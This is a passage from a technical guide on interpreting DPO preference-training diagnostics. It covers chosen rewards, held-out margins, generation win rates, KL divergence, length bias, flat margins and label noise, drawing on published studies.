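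The three rows don't show whether that rule works better than choosing the smallest margin, which also identifies the best configuration. The evidence that the sign works better must come from the other 13 configurations, whose metrics Tang doesn't list. The agent's score on the 97 banking tasks fell from 0.058 before DPO to 0.01 after, so the banking collapse is a loss of only about five tasks. DPO raised the best configuration's overall score from 0.338 to 0.355, but Tang used the same tasks to build the training pairs, select that configuration and measure its score.

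Tang reports no error bars, and without an estimate of the noise, +0.03 is too close to zero for its sign to mean much. Tang also doesn't say whether the rewards come from training or held-out pairs. With at least eight pairs per step, even the shortest of the three runs went through the data about five times. Results from one model on one benchmark are enough reason to plot the chosen reward, but not to treat zero as a general cutoff.

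### When a lower chosen reward is harmless

In open-ended chat, answers can improve when the log-probability of the chosen answers falls moderately. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter Cohere models with DPO and two related losses, trying six settings for each. For 433 prompts, a reward model compared these models' answers with those from models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The best results usually came when the chosen answers had moderate log-probabilities. Maximizing the gap between chosen and rejected answers did not produce the best model, and with DPO, very large gaps often accompanied worse answers after 1,000 steps.

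Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower probability for the chosen answer leaves the model freer to give other good answers. Runs with lower log-probabilities did produce more varied text. On two sets of factual questions, though, models that gave the chosen answers higher probability scored better. These results are correlations, and a closed reward model, rather than people, judged the outputs. They show that displacement and improvement can occur together, but not that one causes the other.

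They also identify two signs that the fall has gone too far. The first is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens while the chosen answers are still losing probability. This entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability among the ten tokens. In the DPO runs it rose at first, as alternatives to the chosen tokens became more likely. When it began to drop, the model had started to concentrate on other tokens, and answer quality often peaked at about the same point. The second sign is a drop in the total probability of the ten tokens, which makes the output more random and can cause the model to switch languages mid-answer. This appeared mainly with the hinge loss, one of the two alternatives to DPO.

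### When to treat it as an alarm

The chosen reward is easiest to interpret on held-out pairs, divided by β and by the number of tokens in the answer. None of these studies gives a safe limit in nats per token, so whether a drop is acceptable depends on what the chosen answers are and what else is changing.

A sustained fall in the chosen answer's probability is most worrying when few other answers would be acceptable, as with refusals, correct tool calls and checked solutions to math problems. If a correct tool call becomes less likely, the lost probability will mostly go to incorrect ones. In open-ended chat, where a prompt has many good answers, a small early fall that levels off is much less worrying, especially if the chosen answers came from a weaker model than the one being trained.

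For any kind of data, it's a bad sign if the chosen reward keeps falling after held-out accuracy stops improving, or if either of Shi and colleagues' two signs appears. The average chosen reward can also hide a problem in one category. If refusals make up 5% of the held-out pairs and their mean chosen reward falls by 3, that lowers the overall mean by only 0.15, so the chosen reward is worth plotting separately for each type of prompt.

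When there is reason for alarm, the most direct check is to generate several new answers to each of the prompts whose chosen answers lost the most probability per token. If the new answers are as good as the chosen ones, the shift in probability is harmless for those prompts, however negative their chosen answers' rewards are.

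## Whether held-out gains appear in the model's own answers

The held-out measures so far all use the probabilities that the policy assigns to chosen and rejected answers written by someone else. Users see only what the policy writes, so a gain on held-out pairs matters to them only if it also improves the answers the policy generates.

### Why equal margins can go with different answers

A preference pair constrains the probabilities of two answers relative to each other and leaves the rest open. In this small example, two policies start from the same reference model:

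| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Policy A | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Policy B | 0.9% | 0.1% | 99% |

Both policies make the chosen answer nine times as likely as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, both have a reward margin of 0.22 and the same loss, and both count as correct. But policy A generates the chosen answer almost half the time, while policy B generates something else 99% of the time. The pair provides no evidence about whether those other answers are any good.

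Real policies resemble policy B from the start, because they almost never write a long chosen answer word for word. Everything they write belongs in the last column. Training on pairs improves those answers only to the extent that it generalizes to them, and they can be very different from the answers in the pairs. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and a 7-billion-parameter model may write like none of them. During scoring, the policy also predicts each token from another writer's text, whereas when it writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens, so an early mistake can affect the whole answer.

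In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reproduced the problem in a toy decision tree with three options at each step. They trained a recurrent network on a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related losses all made the paths in the pair less likely and moved substantial probability to paths outside it, so the effect doesn't depend on anything specific to large language models.

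### Win rate and ranking accuracy in one run

Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with the same settings as in their experiment on misranked pairs. At checkpoints during one epoch, they measured the model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, which was based on GPT-4's judgments of 500 answers the model generated to prompts from the training set. They plotted both measures against how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

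While the trained model stayed close to the reference model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As it moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell. Test loss, which usually rises when a model overfits, was still falling at that point, so a developer who waited for the lowest test loss would have trained past the best win rate.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. They replaced the margin with

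β × (policy's log-probability gap − γ × reference model's log-probability gap)

where γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO and γ = 0 removes the reference model. They trained models at nine values of γ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better when γ was larger and the reference model had more influence.

They speculate that widening the margin far from the reference model damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. The win-rate results come from one model and one dataset. Because the prompts came from the training set, unfamiliar prompts can't explain the decline in win rate. Distance in weights is only a rough guide to how much a model's outputs have changed, since a small change to some weights can affect the outputs more than a large change to others.

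### Quality against distance from the reference model

A more direct measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text:

KL divergence = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over answers y that the policy writes

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical and positive otherwise. The term in brackets is the implicit reward divided by β, so the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers is β times the KL divergence. This average rises as the policy moves away from the reference model in any direction, so a high value doesn't mean that the answers are good.

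Rafailov and colleagues used KL divergence to study over-optimization, in which a policy keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR, using three losses and seven values of β, for 63 combinations in all. The losses were DPO, IPO (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' loss with a finite target margin) and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries for held-out prompts with those in the dataset.

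The win rate rose with KL divergence at first and then fell, for all three losses. A formula from earlier work on reward models described the curve well:

quality = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are fitted constants. Quality peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the hump is better established than its exact shape.

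In the 6.9-billion-parameter runs that moved furthest from the reference model, the win rate usually peaked after about 25% of the first epoch and then fell. The policy had not yet seen any training pair twice, so the decline was not caused by repeated passes over the data, which drove down Zephyr-7B-β's training loss. The exact timing of the peak is uncertain because Rafailov and colleagues took only four intermediate checkpoints per run.

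Over-optimization also depended on model size and the choice of loss. At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger models and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO generally kept divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimization. Rafailov and colleagues found similar patterns with Gemma 2 2B and on HH-RLHF, but they didn't test models larger than 6.9 billion parameters.

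They also checked whether the implicit reward predicted win rates. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The correlation disappeared among IPO models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

The result for the loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale of the loss depends on β and the comparison mixes seven values of β. Reward accuracy doesn't have this problem, but a real relationship would be hard to see if the runs had similar accuracies. Rafailov and colleagues also describe these numbers as training statistics, a limitation that matters less than usual in a one-epoch run.

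Their results also bear on whether to reject checkpoints whose chosen reward is negative. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers, so those answers resemble its own writing. The average chosen reward, divided by β, is then approximately −KL(reference ‖ policy), a quantity that can't be positive, so any substantial change to the policy pushes the chosen reward below zero. When Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall on held-out answers, they found the same hump, with answers improving up to a point as the chosen reward fell and then getting worse.

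### Better classifiers that write worse

A policy trained with one method can also score answers better than a policy trained with another, yet write worse ones. DPO is an offline method, meaning that it uses a fixed set of answers. Online methods repeatedly sample new answers from the current policy and collect preferences on them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling good answers from bad ones, but worse at writing good answers. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly explain the gap on its own.

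The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that Tang, Guo and colleagues used IPO for both kinds of training and that the gap remained with other losses and with larger models. Beating an online-trained policy on held-out pairs is therefore poor evidence that a DPO policy writes better answers. The comparison is more informative within one DPO run, but Chen and colleagues' results show it can fail there too.

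### Early stopping on validation loss

A common response to overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DPO on UltraFeedback, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged each epoch's checkpoint against its starting model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.

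With ordinary DPO, the win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply. For every model, the checkpoint with the highest win rate differed from the one with the lowest validation loss. Higher losses tended to go with better win rates, so the best checkpoints probably came after the loss minimum. This agrees with Zephyr-7B-β's better benchmark scores after three epochs, but in Chen and colleagues' run the win rate peaked before the loss minimum. A fixed rule, such as training for one more epoch after the loss starts to rise, would not have worked in both cases.

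Barla and colleagues also argue that early stopping isn't an option, because win rate can't be monitored during training. This supports the case for their own method, PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which all of them assign high probability. But their experiments show that monitoring is possible. They measured win rate after every epoch, and one table compares other methods with PEPO at each method's best epoch, which they could only identify from those measurements.

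Generating and judging one 8-billion-parameter checkpoint's answers took about 30 minutes on an NVIDIA GH200 and 1.25 hours on an A100, compared with 3.61 hours for an epoch of ordinary training. Those evaluation times are for PEPO, which runs several policies at once, so evaluating a single DPO policy should take no longer. A separate machine can evaluate a saved checkpoint while training continues.

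Barla and colleagues could fairly say that a trainer's standard evaluation loop doesn't produce a win rate, and that measuring one at every step would be impractical. But measuring once per epoch would miss a peak in the first quarter of the first epoch, like the one in Rafailov and colleagues' runs. Barla and colleagues also used a single random seed, so the exact epoch of each peak may differ with another seed.

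Testing a model's own answers takes more work for agents, which have to complete long tasks with software tools. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports validation loss every 200 steps for its supervised fine-tuning runs, but task accuracy at only four checkpoints, because each checkpoint had to complete four benchmarks. In three of these runs, validation loss followed a similar path and was lowest near step 600. One run also had its highest accuracy at step 600, but the other two were most accurate at step 1,396, the last checkpoint tested. For the DPO stage, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose among them by accuracy on development tasks.

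The same problem affects the choice of settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) trained models of several sizes from one family over a dense grid of DPO settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss corresponded only weakly to those that did best on downstream benchmarks. Validation loss is still useful for detecting overconfidence, but none of these studies supports using it alone to find the checkpoint that writes the best answers.

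### Length as a shortcut

A dataset quirk such as a bias towards longer answers can raise both the training and held-out margins. This bias can also raise the win rate, because AI judges tend to prefer longer answers too.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that a small length bias in the data can have a large effect on what a policy writes. They trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets with these average lengths in tokens:

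| Dataset | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 75.7 | 5% |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 35.2 | 8% |

The tuned models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, much longer than if the models had only copied the length of the chosen answers. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

On HH-RLHF with β = 0.1, most of the lengthening happened early. Within the first 10% of an epoch, the policy's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate had already peaked. Over the rest of the two epochs, only length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suspect that the early gain came largely from GPT-4's bias toward long answers. They cite earlier work in which GPT-4's win rates for 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer.

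To test this, they added a length term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(reward margin + α × [chosen length − rejected length])

With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1.0 to the argument of σ. The pair's initial weight in the update falls from 0.50β to 0.27β, so the policy learns less from it. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73β. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained with a length term improved steadily over both epochs and ended with a higher win rate than the ordinary DPO policy. Its answers were about half as long, and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large.

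This suggests that some early peaks in win rate happen because the policy learns the length shortcut first and then stops improving. The length shortcut doesn't explain all over-optimization, though. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the decline may even have been worse.

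An easy first test is to compare the policy with a length-only baseline, which needs no model and predicts that the longer answer in each held-out pair is the chosen one. Suppose the baseline is right on 64% of pairs and the policy on 68%. The policy may have learned little besides length, or it may have learned something else that gives a similar score. Its accuracy on pairs of nearly equal length helps to distinguish these possibilities. If that accuracy is 67%, length isn't the explanation, but if it is 52%, length probably accounts for most of the result.

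A policy can pass this test and still write answers that are much too long. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on the policies' own answers. Part of that correlation is automatic. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token in the policy's own writing adds zero or more on average, so longer answers collect more reward even if the policy has no preference for length. The doubling in answer length is clearer evidence, and it can be checked by counting tokens in a few hundred generated answers.

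### Running the generation test

The test needs a fixed set of prompts that resemble real use and don't appear in the training data. The starting model and every checkpoint answer these prompts with the same sampling settings and length limit. Win rates have peaked as early as 10% of the way through an epoch, so the saved checkpoints should include a few from the first quarter of the first epoch and one from the end of each epoch.

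A judge then compares each answer with a baseline's answer to the same prompt. The baseline has to be the same for every checkpoint. The starting model is a convenient choice because a 50% win rate then means no change. The comparison should hide which model wrote each answer. The judge should compare each pair twice, once in each order, because AI judges can favour an answer for its position. An answer that wins in both orders counts as 1, one that loses in both counts as 0, and a split verdict counts as 0.5. Park and colleagues randomized the order, which removes the bias on average but leaves it in individual verdicts. Using both orders takes twice as many judgments but also shows how often the verdict changes with the order.

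The judge should be a different model from the one that labelled the training pairs, unlike in Zephyr-7B-β's evaluation, where the same model did both. Reading about a hundred of the comparisons yourself is a useful check on any AI judge. Chen and colleagues call human win rates the gold standard, but note that they are costly and depend on who the raters are.

The number of prompts determines how small a change the test can detect. If each verdict is a simple win or loss and the true win rate is 50%:

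| Prompts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.1 | 43.9% to 56.1% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| 805 | 1.8 | 46.5% to 53.5% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 47.8% to 52.2% |

A 53% win rate on 500 prompts is compatible with no improvement. Split verdicts make the errors somewhat smaller. When comparing two checkpoints, it helps to take the difference in their scores on each prompt, as with held-out pairs, or to have the judge compare their answers directly.

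The average length of the answers belongs next to every win rate. If it has changed much, a length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would have been with answers of equal length. One way to get it is to fit a logistic regression to the verdicts:

log-odds of a win = a + b × (policy's answer length − baseline's answer length)

The length-controlled win rate is σ(a). Suppose the policy wins about 60% of the time and its answers are typically 150 tokens longer than the baseline's. If the regression gives a = 0.08 and b = 0.0022, the length-controlled win rate is 52%, and most of the apparent gain is associated with length. The estimate is unreliable when nearly all of the policy's answers are longer, because the data includes few comparisons at equal length. It can also understate the improvement when longer answers are better because they include more useful detail.

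Win rates should also be backed by checks that don't depend on a judge's taste. Chen and colleagues point to several studies in which AI judges missed failures to follow instructions. Programs can run generated code against tests, check final answers to math problems, verify a required format and count refusals. These checks should measure the outcome users care about. For example, on airline tasks, DPO raised the average score of Tang's tool-using agent from 0.667 to 0.713, but the share of tasks in which every action was correct stayed at 46%, so a developer who looked only at the actions would have seen no change.

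The last measurement is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It takes one extra pass over the generated answers to score them under both models. The answers must be sampled at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, or the average difference in log-probability won't estimate the KL divergence. If the win-rate test uses other sampling settings, the KL estimate needs a separate set of answers. Longer answers accumulate more divergence, so a value per token is useful alongside the value per answer.

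There is no general safe limit on KL divergence. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) comes closest to providing one, but it studies optimization against a separate reward model instead of DPO. In its simplified model, the possible gain in quality grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence until the divergence reaches about the logarithm of the number of preference pairs. Ten times as many pairs would raise that threshold by only about 2.3 nats. Experiments in the paper with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters fitted this pattern closely, but nobody has shown that it gives the right limit for a DPO run.

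KL divergence is more useful for interpreting the win-rate curve. If the length-controlled win rate and the task scores rise along with held-out accuracy, the held-out gain also appears in the policy's own answers. If held-out accuracy rises but the win rate changes by less than its error, the policy may only have become better at classifying pairs. If the win rate falls by more than its error while KL divergence keeps growing, the policy is over-optimizing, even if the validation loss is still falling.

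## What a flat training margin means

A training margin can stay at zero from the first step, rise and then level off, or hold steady on average while individual pairs move in opposite directions. The loss helps to distinguish these cases. When the mean margin is 0, the loss is 0.693 only if every pair has a margin of 0. If half of the pairs are at +2 and half are at -2, the mean is still 0, but the loss is 1.13.

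When margins rise on some pairs and fall on others, the cause is often a dataset that merges sources with conflicting preferences. Suppose raters in one source preferred the longer answer, raters in another preferred the shorter one, and the first source supplies 60% of the pairs. A policy that responds only to length has its lowest loss when it favours longer answers by a margin of 0.41. The margin is then +0.41 in the first source and -0.41 in the second, so the mean over all pairs is 0.08. Plotting a separate curve for each source shows the conflict, as does plotting the 10th and 90th percentiles of the per-pair margins.

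It's also worth dividing the margin by β before calling it flat, because a very small β can hide a large movement in nats.

### Faults to rule out first

Several common faults hold the mean margin at or near zero, and they leave different traces in the rest of the log.

| Fault | Mean margin | Gradient | Policy's log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation leaves both answers identical | 0 on the affected pairs | None from those pairs | Those pairs have no effect |
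| Token mask counts only the prompt | 0 | Zero | Constant |
| Reference model updates with the policy | 0 | Normal | Keep moving |
| Labels swapped in half of the pairs | Near 0, with a spread between pairs | Normal | Move |
| Learning rate too low | Near 0, rising slowly | Normal | Barely move |

Truncation makes the two texts in a pair identical when a long prompt uses up the whole length limit, or when the two answers share a long opening and the cut comes before their first difference. If this affects 30% of the pairs, reward accuracy can't exceed 70%, because identical texts get equal rewards and TRL doesn't count ties as wins. Counting the pairs whose token sequences match after truncation takes a few lines of code.

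The token mask determines which tokens count towards an answer's log-probability. If the mask counts only the prompt, both answers get the same total and the margin stays at zero. Counting the prompt as well as the answer is less harmful, because the prompt's tokens have the same probability in both sequences and cancel in the margin. The logged log-probabilities will still be far too low. Printing the tokens the mask keeps for two or three pairs is enough to catch either mistake.

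The most dangerous of these faults is a reference model that updates with the policy. This can happen if the code uses the same model object twice instead of making a copy, or if it fails to switch off an adapter when it computes the reference probabilities. The margin is then zero and the loss 0.693 at every step, so the policy appears not to be training. But every pair keeps its full starting weight of β/2, so the policy keeps moving without the usual slowdown. A change in `logps/chosen` or `logps/rejected` on a fixed set of pairs while the margin stays at zero is a sign of this fault.

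Some methods replace the reference model on purpose. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) studies an iterative form of DPO that makes the current policy the new reference model at the start of each round. The margin in such a run should return to zero each time the reference model is replaced.

If every label is swapped, the training margin still rises, because the policy learns the reversed preferences just as easily. The held-out margin falls, provided the held-out labels are correct. Swapped labels can keep the training margin flat only when they are mixed with correct ones, for example when someone merges two files that list the chosen and rejected answers in opposite orders.

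A low learning rate is easy to recognize if the margin is rising slowly. Many schedules start the rate near zero and raise it over the first tenth of training, so a flat start may be normal. The number format can also keep the margin flat. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so a step of 5 × 10^-7 leaves a weight of that size unchanged if the trainer keeps the weights only in bfloat16. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the trained weights avoids this.

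### Plateaus that come from the settings

A margin that rises and then levels off may have reached the point where the updates are too small to matter. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models this with a tolerance τ. Training on a pair effectively stops when its weight in the update, β × σ(−m), falls to τ. Solving for the margin gives

margin at the plateau = log(β/τ − 1)

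and dividing by β gives the movement of the log-probability gap in nats. Every pair starts with a weight of β/2, so if β is 2τ or less, training never gets going. Above that, the final movement in nats increases with β until β is about 4.6τ and then decreases.

To test this, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, at 14 values of β, using plain gradient descent and the same learning rate each time. The table shows six of these runs, measured on held-out pairs at each run's best epoch. The last column is the gap movement multiplied by β, which is what a trainer would log.

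| β | Gap movement (nats) | KL divergence per token | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 0.07 | 1.64 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

The policy moved furthest at β = 0.0025, but the logged margin kept rising as β increased to 0.3, where the policy had barely moved. At β = 0.001, the logged margin would be 0.03 and the loss about 0.68, which looks like a failed run even though the gap had moved by 28 nats.

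The peak's position implies that τ is about 0.0006 in this setup. The predicted curve fits the measured movements well, but only when multiplied by a freely chosen factor of about 0.35, because the formula describes a single pair and the measurements are averages over many. At β = 0.01, the formula gives a margin of 2.75, while the measured mean was 0.75. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same runs the curve is meant to explain, so the fit supports the curve's shape more than its exact values.

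τ combines the random noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate and the finite length of the run. The experiments don't separate these causes, but some simple checks can. If the margin levels off at 0.4, a typical pair still has about 80% of its starting weight, so the fading of the sigmoid can't be the main reason. At a margin of 6, it could be, and there is little left to gain. To test for learning-rate decay, restart from a checkpoint on the plateau and hold the rate constant at its peak value. If the margin starts climbing again, the schedule had stopped it, as it probably did at the end of the Zephyr-7B-β run. A larger batch tests for gradient noise in the same way.

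With Adam, a small β rarely causes a flat margin, because the optimizer largely cancels its effect. The cancellation fails only when the gradients are so small that the tiny constant Adam adds for numerical stability dominates. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training this happened at a β of around 10^-5 for a Mamba-2 model on HH-RLHF and around 10^-6 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, β values of 10^-6 and below left the policy close to the reference model, while the policy trained normally at β = 0.001. A flat margin with Adam at β = 0.1 therefore probably has another cause.

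Two runs that level off at the same height can also differ greatly in KL divergence and win rate. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback with gradient descent, once with β = 0.01 and once with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six epochs, the validation losses were 0.521 and 0.522. But the first run had a KL divergence per token of 0.81 and a length-controlled win rate of 48.6% on AlpacaEval 2, while the second had 0.28 and 62.4%. The second policy had moved less but wrote better answers, at least according to the judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so a plateau isn't necessarily something to fix.

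Finally, some losses are designed to make the margin level off. IPO pulls every margin towards 0.5. SLiC's hinge loss gives no further gradient for a pair once its margin reaches 1. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong, and its target margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1. With these losses, a margin that levels off near its target is a sign that training has worked.

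### How far noisy labels hold the margin down

Ordinary DPO has no built-in target, but wrong labels can create one. Suppose someone flips a random share ε of otherwise perfect labels, and the policy can tell which answer is really better but can't memorize individual pairs. By the earlier result for divided raters, its loss is lowest when it favours the better answer by log((1 − ε)/ε). The logged margin is positive on the correctly labelled pairs and negative on the flipped ones, so its mean is

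mean margin = (1 − 2ε) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

| Share flipped (ε) | Size of each margin | Mean margin | Reward accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 60% | 0.67 |

The mean training margin falls quickly as label noise increases, because noise makes the policy less confident and also reverses the sign of the margin on more pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped, the margin curve looks almost the same as the curve from a run that learned nothing, even though the policy may prefer the better answer in every pair.

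Real noise is uneven, and that raises the mean. If 5% of the labels are wrong in half of the dataset and 35% in the other half, the average is still 20% and the accuracy still 80%, but the best mean margin is 1.42 instead of 0.83. The formula therefore gives the lowest mean margin that a calibrated policy can have at a given accuracy, which makes it a useful check on pairs the policy hasn't trained on. With a for the reward accuracy, a mean margin below

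(2a − 1) × log(a/(1 − a))

means that the policy is underconfident, so noise can't be the only thing keeping the margin low.

In the zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora log, the mean held-out margin at step 100 was only 0.03, although the formula gives 0.34 for the policy's accuracy of about 70%. The policy already ordered the pairs almost as well as it would at the end, but it needed more training to widen the margins. By step 900, the margin was above the formula's value of 0.51. If a margin stalls above the formula's value, it may have reached the limit set by the data, but if it stalls well below, the likely cause is the learning rate, the schedule or the length of the run.

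Noise can flatten the margin without doing much harm to the policy. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often a policy picks the right answer on new pairs after training on noisy labels. In their theoretical model, the policy chooses between two one-token answers. The model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each correct answer. The clusters are tighter when a quantity called γ is larger. If they are tight and far enough apart, and training stops early, the error rate stays close to zero for any flip rate up to

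1/2 − (a term proportional to ((2 + γ)/γ) × sqrt(log N / N))

where N is the number of training pairs. Below this threshold, the bound on the error rate doesn't depend on the amount of noise at all.

Loose or overlapping clusters require much more data. The number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ² × (1 − 2ε)²), so raising the share of flipped labels (ε) from 10% to 40% multiplies that number by 16. At 50%, the labels carry no information, and accuracy falls to chance.

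Im and Li also consider uncertain labels, which are more likely to be wrong when the two answers are close in quality. This describes most human disagreement better than random flipping does, and the results are nearly the same.

They tested the theory on Llama-3.1-8B with statements that do or don't express a particular behaviour. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the two clusters were well separated, with centres 18.3 apart. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the centres were only 5.1 apart. After two epochs of DPO, accuracy on the first behaviour held up until a large share of the labels were wrong, while accuracy on the second began to fall steadily once a small share were wrong. IPO and SLiC gave similar results.

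Im and Li measured accuracy, not margins, but their results fit the formula. With 20% of the labels flipped, the formula gives a mean margin on fresh pairs that levels off at 0.83. Accuracy against the noisy labels can't exceed 80%, but accuracy against correct labels can be close to 100%. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, which would put the mean margin at about 0.55 if the errors were spread evenly. A few hundred carefully checked held-out labels can show whether a low margin comes from a poor policy or only from label errors.

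### Why noise rarely explains a flat margin over several epochs

The formula applies only when the policy can't memorize the labels. This condition holds fairly well in the first epoch. In later epochs, a policy with enough capacity can memorize the wrong labels too. Noise should therefore limit held-out margins and first-epoch margins, but not the training margin from the second epoch on.

UltraFeedback provides a test because different teams have trained on nearly the same labels with different settings. Zephyr-7B-β's average training loss in the first epoch was about what the formula gives when 23% of the labels are wrong, but by the third epoch it fell to 0.01. Whatever limited the margin in the first epoch stopped limiting it once the pairs began to repeat.

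In Kruzhilov's three-epoch runs on UltraFeedback, there was little memorization. The paper reports training loss on a different scale, but the final values convert to about 0.52 for β = 0.01 and 0.51 for β = 0.02. The matching validation losses were 0.535 and 0.536, so the policies fitted the training pairs only slightly better than new ones, even on the third pass.

Since the labels were nearly the same, label noise can't explain why one training loss fell to 0.01 and the others stayed above 0.5. The runs differed in almost everything else. Tunstall and colleagues trained all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model with AdamW, while Kruzhilov trained small adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model with plain gradient descent. The comparison supports checking capacity, settings and possible faults when a training margin stays flat over repeated epochs, though it doesn't show which difference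 mattered most.

Contradictory labels are an exception. If raters disagree about the same two answers and the dataset lists each vote as a separate row, no policy can satisfy both sides, however much capacity it has. Cycles cause the same problem. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the three margins always add up to zero, so their mean can't rise. Tsai and colleagues note that DPO can't represent preferences like these because it gives each answer a single score. It's worth checking for duplicate pairs with opposite labels before assuming the model is at fault.

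### Capacity and pairs that are too hard

Many people run DPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each of the chosen weight matrices. The rank is the width of these thin matrices, and the number of trained weights is proportional to it. Judging by the number of trained weights, a low rank often isn't the reason a policy can't fit its training data. Kruzhilov's adapters for Qwen3-4B had rank 16 and about 33 million trained weights, or more than 500 for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs. Even at rank 1 there would be about 34 per pair, and each pair has only one label to memorize. Counting weights isn't a precise measure of capacity, because an adapter can change the model only in certain ways. Still, in a run like this one it makes more sense to suspect the learning rate and the optimizer first.

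Model size matters more for what a policy can learn from fresh pairs. Im and Li compared three Llama models on the same two behaviours:

| Model | Distance between clusters, safety precautions | Distance between clusters, acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter model had the smallest distances and lost accuracy fastest as the labels got noisier. The instruction-tuned model had the largest distances and did best, although it's the same size as the middle model. How well a model separates the pairs therefore depends on its earlier training as well as its size, so the same labels can produce a margin that grows in one model and stays flat in another.

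A pair is too hard for a model if the model can't detect what makes one answer better. For example, a small model may be unable to detect a subtle error in the tenth line of a rejected math solution, which makes the label effectively random for that model. The margin then stays near zero on pairs the model hasn't seen before. In later epochs, the model can raise the margin only by memorizing details unrelated to the error.

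Some researchers think it's better to leave such pairs out. According to Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, a method from a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues on the hidden risks of difficult examples favours pairs with a large policy margin and little reward-model uncertainty, to keep training stable. When Qi and colleagues used it to select 10% of the pairs from four datasets, the resulting DPO models had length-controlled win rates no higher than those of models trained on a random 10%. This is weak evidence against avoiding hard pairs, because Qi and colleagues were proposing a rival method.

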